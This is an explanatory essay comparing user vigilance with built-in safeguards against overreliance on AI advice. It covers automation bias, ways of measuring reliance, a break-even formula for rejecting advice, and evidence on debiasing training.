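# Individual vigilance versus built-in safeguards against AI overreliance

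## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong AI advice, especially where the person would have done better alone. In a 2023 court case, for example, lawyers filed a brief that cited six earlier decisions a language model had made up. Looking up citations is routine work for lawyers, yet they filed the brief without knowing the cases were invented. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the incident to argue that skilled professionals also overrely on AI, especially when an answer sounds plausible and they have little time to examine it.

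There are two broad ways to prevent such errors. One is to make users more sceptical of what an AI system tells them, through training, warnings and practice. The other is to design the tool or procedure so that a check takes place whether or not the user has doubts. To compare the two, researchers need a measure of overreliance, and the most obvious measures are misleading.

The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting correct AI advice. Both words describe what people do, which may differ from how they feel about the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust would miss that customer's reliance.

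### Automation bias

Research on overreliance is older than today's AI. By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating routes, monitoring systems and announcing faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study how pilots and students behaved when such an aid failed. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They called the resulting errors automation bias, but the term now means the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

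Overreliance produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to announce it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a commission error in simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The experimenters programmed the crew-alerting display to announce a nonexistent engine fire. During preparation, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to go on.

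Those flights had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the pilots would have erred as often without the aid. Skitka made that comparison for omission errors in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, using 80 undergraduates and a simplified flight simulation. Every student had to respond to the same 100 events. Half the students also had an automated aid, which stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

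Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they could see accurate gauges. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those who did not. Students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Many still made errors by relying on it, so a low opinion of an aid evidently does little to prevent overreliance.

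A commission error is overreliance as defined above. An omission error, in which the user treats the aid's silence as advice that nothing is wrong, is closely related.

### The standard experiment

In most experiments on AI advice now, a participant judges a case, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers adopted this design from older work on human advisers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers that measure reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them used such a sequence.

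The first answer shows what the participant would have done alone, and Schemmer and colleagues build their definitions on it. They count only cases where the AI's advice differs from the first answer, because when the two match, a final answer that agrees with the advice doesn't show whether the participant relied on it. Underreliance is keeping a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice, and overreliance is abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice.

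This definition is strict. A broader one also counts people who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI confirmed. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers that used the broader count, ten that used the strict one and two that used a third scheme, so two published overreliance rates may not be comparable. The strict count isolates the harm the advice caused, while the broader count is more useful for learning how many wrong recommendations reach a patient or a court.

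Asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, meaning a design that interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision. The experiment may therefore reduce the behaviour it is meant to measure.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest statistic from such an experiment is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to collect but nearly useless on its own. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, using an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven of them. A person who follows the AI on seven decisions has an agreement rate of 70%. They score 100% if they follow only the right recommendations, but 40% if they follow all three wrong ones and override three right ones.

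Discrimination is the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, as opposed to accepting more or less of all advice. Blanket scepticism means rejecting more advice whether it is right or wrong. A researcher who reports only that a warning lowered agreement with the AI has not shown whether the warning improved discrimination or produced blanket scepticism.

Final accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise even as people reject less of an AI's wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. Final accuracy was 61.8% with the simpler display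 and 66.9% with the fuller one. Participants with the fuller display followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). Their accuracy was higher because they agreed with the AI more and it was usually right, though they would have reached 75% by accepting every overall verdict.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to put the two problems on one scale. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of siding with the AI when the AI's answer differs from the person's own. They then imagine an ideal chooser who sees both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right given the information available. Call the ideal chooser's expected score R and the real participants' score B. Between them lies a third score, Rm, which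 the ideal chooser would get if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The total shortfall then splits in two:

R − B = (R − Rm) + (Rm − B)

The term R − Rm is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. The term Rm − B is the loss from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. (They divide both by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone, so that experiments with different scoring become comparable.)

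They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants sided with the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but the loss from that excess was very small. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so simply telling participants to trust the AI less would have gained them almost nothing.

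Guo and colleagues also use the word overreliance differently from most researchers, to mean siding with the AI too often across many cases. In their view, a single acceptance of wrong advice may be a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They are right that the person may not be to blame, but the answer is still wrong, and the case-by-case definition is more convenient for counting errors.

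### When rejecting advice pays

A short formula shows how much discrimination a user needs. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the user working alone. Let *c* be the share of right advice that the user rejects, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. To reject advice here means to set it aside and answer alone. If the user's errors are independent of the AI's, then

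final accuracy = a(1 − c) + a·c·h + (1 − a)·w·h

The first term covers correct advice that the user accepts. The second covers correct advice that the user rejects before reaching the correct answer alone. The third covers wrong advice that the user rejects and replaces with a correct answer, while wrong advice that the user accepts adds nothing to the total.

Take an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time.

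| What the user does | Right advice rejected (c) | Wrong advice rejected (w) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Rejects 30% of all advice | 30% | 30% | 74% |
| Rejects selectively | 10% | 60% | 84% |
| Discriminates perfectly | 0% | 100% | 92% |

A user who rejects 30% of all advice cuts overreliance by almost a third but gets fewer answers right. Even a user who accepts all the correct advice and rejects all the wrong advice reaches only 92% accuracy, because after rejecting wrong advice they find the right answer only 60% of the time.

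The break-even point follows from comparing gain with cost. Rejecting wrong advice gains (1 − a)·w·h. Rejecting right advice costs a·c·(1 − h), since the user loses only where the unaided answer is wrong. Rejection therefore raises accuracy above that of the AI alone when

w/c > a(1 − h) / ((1 − a)h)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7. A user who is less than 2.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice would therefore do better by accepting all of it.

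Blanket scepticism has a ratio of exactly 1. If the user rejects a share *r* of all advice, the formula reduces to a − r(a − h), which is lower than *a* whenever the AI is more accurate than the user. Indiscriminate doubt therefore helps only people who are more accurate than the AI. Schemmer and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same result. If an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow it when it is better on average and never follow it when it is worse. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews and found that always following the AI would have outperformed the participants in every condition they reanalysed.

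In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the advice means choosing the other option, so overriding right advice always produces an error and overriding wrong advice always corrects one. If a is the AI's accuracy, people outperform the AI only when their rate of overriding wrong advice is more than a/(1 − a) times their rate of overriding right advice. For the used-car experiment, that threshold is 3. The ratio was about 1.4 for participants who saw only the overall verdict and about 1.6 for those with the fullest display, so both groups were less accurate than the AI.

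The independence assumption probably overstates the user's score, because cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose the same user is right 65% of the time when the AI is right and only 40% of the time when it is wrong, which still averages 60%. The threshold then rises from 2.7 to 3.5, and the selective user in the table scores 82% instead of 84%. The formula also gives every error the same weight, though a missed tumour and a needless second scan are not equally bad. It also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, but a language model's output is often partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

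### Vigilance and built-in safeguards

Vigilance is the user's own effort to notice when advice deserves doubt and to check it. A built-in safeguard is a feature of the tool or procedure that triggers a check without the user having to think of it. They differ in when the check occurs, who supplies the effort, and whether the user can skip it.

A lawyer who relies on vigilance checks a citation only if it looks odd, has to do all the work, and may skip the check on a busy afternoon. Filing software could instead look up every citation at every filing and reject any brief containing a case it cannot find. The lawyer would not have to do the check and could not bypass it.

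Many measures have features of both individual vigilance and built-in safeguards. For example, a form that hides the AI's advice until the user has entered an answer leaves the effort with the user, but it is a safeguard because the user cannot skip the step and does not have to remember it. The classification therefore depends less on who does the work than on whether someone has to feel suspicious to do it. It also doesn't determine whether a measure is effective. A safeguard that leads people to reject right advice along with wrong can miss the break-even ratio, just as a warning can.

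A warning label ("AI can make mistakes") counts as a vigilance measure because, even if it appears at the right moment, the user must make the effort to check and can freely ignore it. Skitka tested something close to this in another simulation with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction from the aid. Although the prompt was well timed, it had no detectable effect on errors of either kind.

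An optional "check this" button is harder to classify. Once the user presses it, the tool checks the answer, perhaps by searching for sources or asking another model. But the user has to think of pressing it, and the advice that most needs checking often looks fine. The button makes vigilance easier but doesn't replace it. If the check instead runs on every answer unless the user turns it off, it becomes a safeguard, though a weak one if many users do.

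A compulsory delay is even harder to classify. Mishra and colleagues made their participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car before moving on. Nobody could skip the wait, and it came at the moment of decision, so it resembles a safeguard on two of the three questions. But the delay guaranteed only time, and participants still decided whether to use it to compare details such as price and mileage.

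## What vigilance asks of a user

The lawyers who filed invented citations had the skill to catch them and good reason to try. They apparently never felt the doubt that would have sent them to look. The case for vigilance assumes that users will feel such doubt when it matters and act on it. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. **Signal.** When advice is wrong, something about the advice or its source gives the user a reason for doubt.
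2. **Attention.** The user notices that reason.
3. **Ability.** The user can check the advice and find a better answer.
4. **Motive.** The user thinks the check is worth the effort.

A user catches an AI's wrong answer only if the answer gives some reason for doubt and the user notices that reason, is able to check the answer, and does check it. Moderate failure rates at each step add up quickly. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, the user catches about 41% of wrong answers.

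The signal must also be more common in wrong advice than in right advice. Otherwise, a user who feels doubt but cannot check will end up doubting all advice, however attentive or motivated they are.

### The signal

People constantly judge what others tell them, mostly without effort. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for this because speakers' interests rarely match listeners' exactly. It compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust one another not to collide, but each keeps track of where the others are heading, usually without being aware of it, and becomes more careful when somebody behaves oddly. Vigilance in this sense runs in the background and can set off the deliberate checking that warnings and training try to encourage.

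Some of the cues concern the source. A good informant must be both competent and well-meaning, and both can vary with the topic. For example, Joan may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging this case by case takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. They also consider past accuracy, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before.

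Other cues concern the content. A listener has to recall related beliefs to understand a claim, and may then notice that they conflict with it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of hearing that Gil, whom you believe to be a doctor, is 22. Medical training takes years, so you must doubt either the speaker or your belief about Gil.

Most of these cues for judging human speakers work less well for AI. A person who writes fluently and in detail about tax law probably knows some tax law, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. It usually isn't selling anything, so the user has no obvious ulterior motive to look out for. Its past accuracy helps users estimate how often it is right but does little to identify which answers are wrong. Users can still check answers against what they already believe, but only where they know something relevant, and people often consult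 an AI because they don't.

Users do get some signal about whether a chatbot's answer is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured this in three experiments at the Wharton School, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

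Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of the AI's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. By the break-even formula, people who are right 45.8% of the time alone need a ratio of 1.2 to improve on an AI that is right half the time, as this one roughly was, so the participants' ratio was high enough. It would be too low if the AI were right 80% of the time, when they would need 4.7.

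Participants' confidence also did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers they received rose. It averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data support a somewhat weaker claim. They recorded what people answered, so a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed bad advice would have erred without it. Accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

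### Attention and motive

Users in a hurry have less attention to spare. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the limit, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 25.4% of its wrong answers and 19.7% of its right ones. With the limit, they rejected 27.7% of the wrong answers and 32.6% of the right ones. Hurried people were thus no more credulous than the others, but what little discrimination the unhurried group showed had disappeared. (The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so time pressure may have had no effect on discrimination.)

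The third experiment has the most favorable result for vigilance. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, and 7.8% of the right advice, compared with 12.4%. They were therefore about 5.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, compared with 1.6 times in the other group, so they were better at telling the two apart. Since they solved 64.2% of puzzles correctly without AI, rejecting advice at that ratio would make them more accurate than even an AI that was right 80% of the time.

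Even so, these participants followed most of the wrong advice, and their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was 45.5%, well below what they managed without it. Shaw and Nave also gave rewards and feedback together, so nobody can tell from this experiment which of them helped. This matters in practice because many people who use AI at work have plenty at stake, but few find out within seconds whether an answer was right. Besides motivating participants, feedback supplies some of the missing signal, since a participant who follows the chatbot and is then marked wrong learns that it makes mistakes.

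In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (July 2026) varied financial incentives but not feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

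The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payments at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

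The fall from 44% to 3% was the largest, but accuracy also fell in the other four cases. Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they already had the correct one or would have reached it themselves. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

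The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is easy to overinterpret. People have little reason to decline to answer when a wrong guess carries no penalty, and participants had no way of knowing that this AI was so bad at these questions. Taking an AI's answer instead of saying "I don't know" is often sensible if the AI is usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that case.

Experiments of this type also face an older objection. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people invented statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted when that word appeared tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that the mind accepts what it hears before examining it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In later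 experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Film trivia seems about as unimportant, so perhaps people just weren't making an effort.

Results from the groups with money at stake address part of this objection. In the third experiment, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got 76% wrong. If they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. Money made people more careful: they asked for the AI's answer less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. But they were still far less accurate and far less cautious than people without AI. Ten cents is a small sum, though, and a surgeon or an accountant has stronger reasons to check.

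Some people are also more motivated to think carefully than others. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition (a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) did better when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. These are correlations, but they suggest that a safeguard that depends on users enjoying hard thinking will protect some users much less than others.

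### The ability to check

Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the user can replace it with something better. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Roughly a quarter of rejections therefore still ended in a wrong answer. Under the 30-second limit, participants who rejected the chatbot's answer were about twice as likely to get the puzzle wrong as right, though running out of time also counted as a wrong answer.

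If relying on AI makes people worse at the task, it also weakens the skill they need to catch the AI's errors. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, a user whose own accuracy falls from 60% to 50% would need to be 4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, up from 2.7 times.

The best causal evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the group that had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% compared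 with 11%), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the results were 76% against 89%, and the AI group skipped more often (8% compared with 1%).

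Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards. Lost practice is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The comparison group had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with AI had mostly copied answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain that contrast. The tests came within minutes, so these experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

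In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025, presented at CHI 2026) had 67 participants judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged some items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

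This result is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the change was not statistically significant. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness within the session may explain part of the larger drop, and they had no comparison group that did the same task without AI. They had also removed in advance every item the chatbot misclassified, so participants were learning to rely on a source that was reliable. Still, a month of practice with an accurate chatbot did not make people detectably better on their own, although about a quarter of them felt they were improving, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

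Evidence from experienced professionals is scarcer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some or all of the fall. But unlike the online experiments, it covered skilled people doing their real job over several months.

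Together these studies make it plausible that heavy reliance on AI reduces people's ability to work without it, at least for a while. None of them measured whether people also became worse at spotting an AI's mistakes. That seems likely when checking means redoing the task, as it does with fractions, but less so when checking is easier than the task. Looking up a citation, for example, takes much less skill than writing a brief.

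### Individual minds and their surroundings

Two writers on belief and trust offer different explanations for why people accept falsehoods, and they would seek different remedies.

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that whether people form good beliefs depends mostly on their epistemic environment, meaning the sources, institutions and signs of expertise around them. Nobody can verify more than a tiny part of what they believe, so it is rational to defer to people who appear to know. Someone with false beliefs about vaccines may be reasoning about as well as anyone else, but from unreliable sources, such as journals that imitate real ones. Levy doubts that urging such people to think for themselves will help, because amateurs who investigate a technical subject alone often do worse than those who defer.

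On this view, a user who accepts an AI's invented citation has done nothing unusual. The citation looks like a real one, and that is normally good evidence that it is real. The remedy is to change what reaches the user, for example by checking citations automatically.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly supposed. Propaganda and advertising change few minds, and people in doubt tend to keep the opinion they had. Research on advice is consistent with this. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even though moving further would make them more accurate. If Mercier's argument also holds for AI, people will learn to adjust their reliance once errors have visible consequences, and warnings may do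 harm by adding to underreliance.

Mercier and Levy both think that trusting others is mostly reasonable, but they disagree about how well the cues that guide trust still work. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people became far more discriminating once they had rewards and could see their mistakes, which supports Mercier. The film experiments support Levy, because money alone did little for people who had no good way to tell that an answer was wrong. With AI advice, much therefore depends on whether users find out about errors soon enough to learn from them, which they often don't.

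Mercier's own theory of reasoning also gives limited support to relying on users to check AI answers alone. In *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, he argues that biases make solitary reasoning hazardous but can be useful in an argument, where each side looks for weaknesses in the other's case. A user who is alone and already finds an AI's answer appealing is likely to think of reasons to accept it, so a colleague who disagrees would be a better check.

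Levy's position also has a difficulty, because someone has to keep the environment trustworthy. Sperber and colleagues point out that most communication is honest partly because vigilant listeners leave speakers less to gain from dishonesty. Similarly, if no user ever checked an answer, AI companies might hear about fewer errors and have less reason to fix them. Vigilance could then be worth encouraging even if it rarely protects the vigilant user, since a few users who check carefully and report what they find can protect many who don't.

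## What training against bias has achieved

Vigilance will protect many users only if people can learn it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to train people out of systematic errors of judgment, mostly ones unrelated to AI. They use the term debiasing for any attempt to reduce such errors, whether by training people or by changing the procedure they follow. The research on training matters for AI advice because in both cases a person has to notice that an answer that feels right may be wrong, and know what to do about it.

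### Warnings and the bias blind spot

In an influential early review, Baruch Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982), the psychologist compared attempts to remove a bias with the way engineers load a design until it breaks. If a bias survives every attempt, it is robust, and if one attempt removes it, researchers learn something about its cause. Fischhoff distinguished four grades of training, from the least demanding to the most:

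1. Warn people that the bias exists.
2. Describe the bias, including the direction in which it pushes judgment.
3. Give people feedback on their own judgments.
4. Train them extensively, with coaching and practice.

Much of the evidence concerned overconfidence. If people are 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 70 should be right. According to Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the research project behind the review, participants in a typical study were 80% confident on average but 65% correct. Even when they claimed to be certain, they could be wrong a fifth of the time. Warning them about overconfidence, raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions didn't help, but intensive training with personal feedback did, both in the laboratory and among weather forecasters.

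Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once something has happened, that one could have seen it coming. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

Someone warned that people are overconfident still has to recognise which of their own judgments are affected, decide how far to correct each one, and find a better way of reaching an answer. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) point out in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that correcting a faulty intuition takes both attention and at least a rough grasp of the right rule. A warning may briefly make people more attentive, but it doesn't teach them the rule.

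People also tend to think that warnings apply to somebody else. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, persists even in people who are good at spotting the same biases in others. One likely reason is that a biased judgment doesn't feel biased. As Soll and colleagues describe, people interpret ambiguous information in favour of the option they already lean towards. When they check their own thinking for bias, they find what look like good reasons. Similarly, a user can sincerely believe that people trust chatbots too much and still see nothing wrong with the answer on the screen.

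Accepting that a bias applies to oneself doesn't solve the problem either. In a study that Perceptronics summarised, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academics who specialised in research on confidence, 15 people who had trained in estimating probabilities a year earlier, and 12 people with no training. On average, the academics were not overconfident and were, if anything, slightly underconfident. But they were no better than untrained people at telling which of their answers were more likely to be right. They had lowered their confidence in all their answers, applying blanket scepticism to their own judgment. Eight people are a very small sample, but the result shows how a well-informed person can correct for a bias without getting better at judging which answers to trust. The people with earlier training did somewhat better than the untrained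 group.

### Practice with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980) provides the best evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence. Participants made 200 probability estimates in each of 11 sessions, with comprehensive feedback after each session. They learned a good deal, nearly all of it from the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. What participants learned carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

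Other researchers taught rules of reasoning. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Geoffrey Fong and their colleagues gave people short lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) recount in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that those who had the lessons reasoned better about matters such as lotteries, slot machines and athletic performance.

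Fong and his colleagues also studied undergraduates taking a statistics course. They asked the students, for example, why outstanding first-year athletes often do worse in their second year. An exceptional season usually involves some luck, so a more ordinary one is likely to follow, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Many people instead look for a cause such as complacency. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, put the course's effect at 0.42 to 0.48 standard deviations for how often students gave statistical explanations, and 0.26 to 0.40 for how good their explanations were. Psychologists conventionally regard 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

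A project funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm produced much larger effects from much less teaching. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

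The first experiment dealt with the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The second dealt with anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one sees), judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, and assuming that others think as one does. Across both experiments, 481 people completed the training, and 388 of them took a final test online two or three months later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell from before training.

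| Training | Fall right after training | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game did better in both experiments, though by week 12 of the second its lead had fallen just short of statistical significance. The game offered practice and personal feedback, but it also lasted twice as long, and Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly why it worked better.

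Right after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases and telling them apart than people who had played the game. In the first experiment, the video group scored 69 out of 100 on this and the game group scored 59. Yet the game players' own answers were less biased. Recognising a bias in a test question is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, and practice seems to help people avoid bias more than explanation does.

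The game even reduced the bias blind spot, by almost one standard deviation, and most of that reduction remained after two months. But a lower score means only that people rate their own bias as closer to everyone else's. They may still fail to notice an error while making it.

Forecasting offers a more realistic test. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) criticised earlier training studies for relying too heavily on students with little reason to master the task, and on one-off exercises that gave them no chance to learn. They tested training in four years of tournaments where volunteers estimated the probability of real political events. The training, known as CHAMPS KNOW, took less than an hour and combined advice on avoiding biases with advice on political analysis. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones on a score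 based on the gap between the stated probability and what happened. The gain was modest, but the training was short and nobody yet knew the answers to the questions. The forecasters also kept practising the task they had trained for.

### The size of the average effect

Individual successes can make debiasing training look more effective than it is, because failed attempts attract less notice. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, searched for every randomised trial of debiasing training in education and found 54, with 10,941 participants. They pooled results on how often people committed biases from 41 of the studies and found an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

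The difference between the trained and untrained averages, in standard deviations, is g. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The confidence interval for that percentage is 56% to 65%. If half of an untrained group falls for some bias, about 40% of a trained group would.

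To see what an effect of this size might do for AI advice, take Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where participants rejected 20.2% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Shifting the first figure by 0.26 standard deviations would raise it to about 28%, which is useful but leaves most wrong answers in place. If the training made people equally more doubtful of right answers, they would reject about 12% of those too. The ratio between the two rates would then fall from 2.8 to 2.4, so the training would have reduced overreliance while making users' rejections less selective. (This is only an illustration. None of the trials in the review tested whether debiasing training changes how people use AI.)

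Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, such as doubtful randomisation or missing participants. They also found some risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Most of the trials measured improvement on the kind of task the training targeted, so the average mainly shows that people can learn to do better on such tasks.

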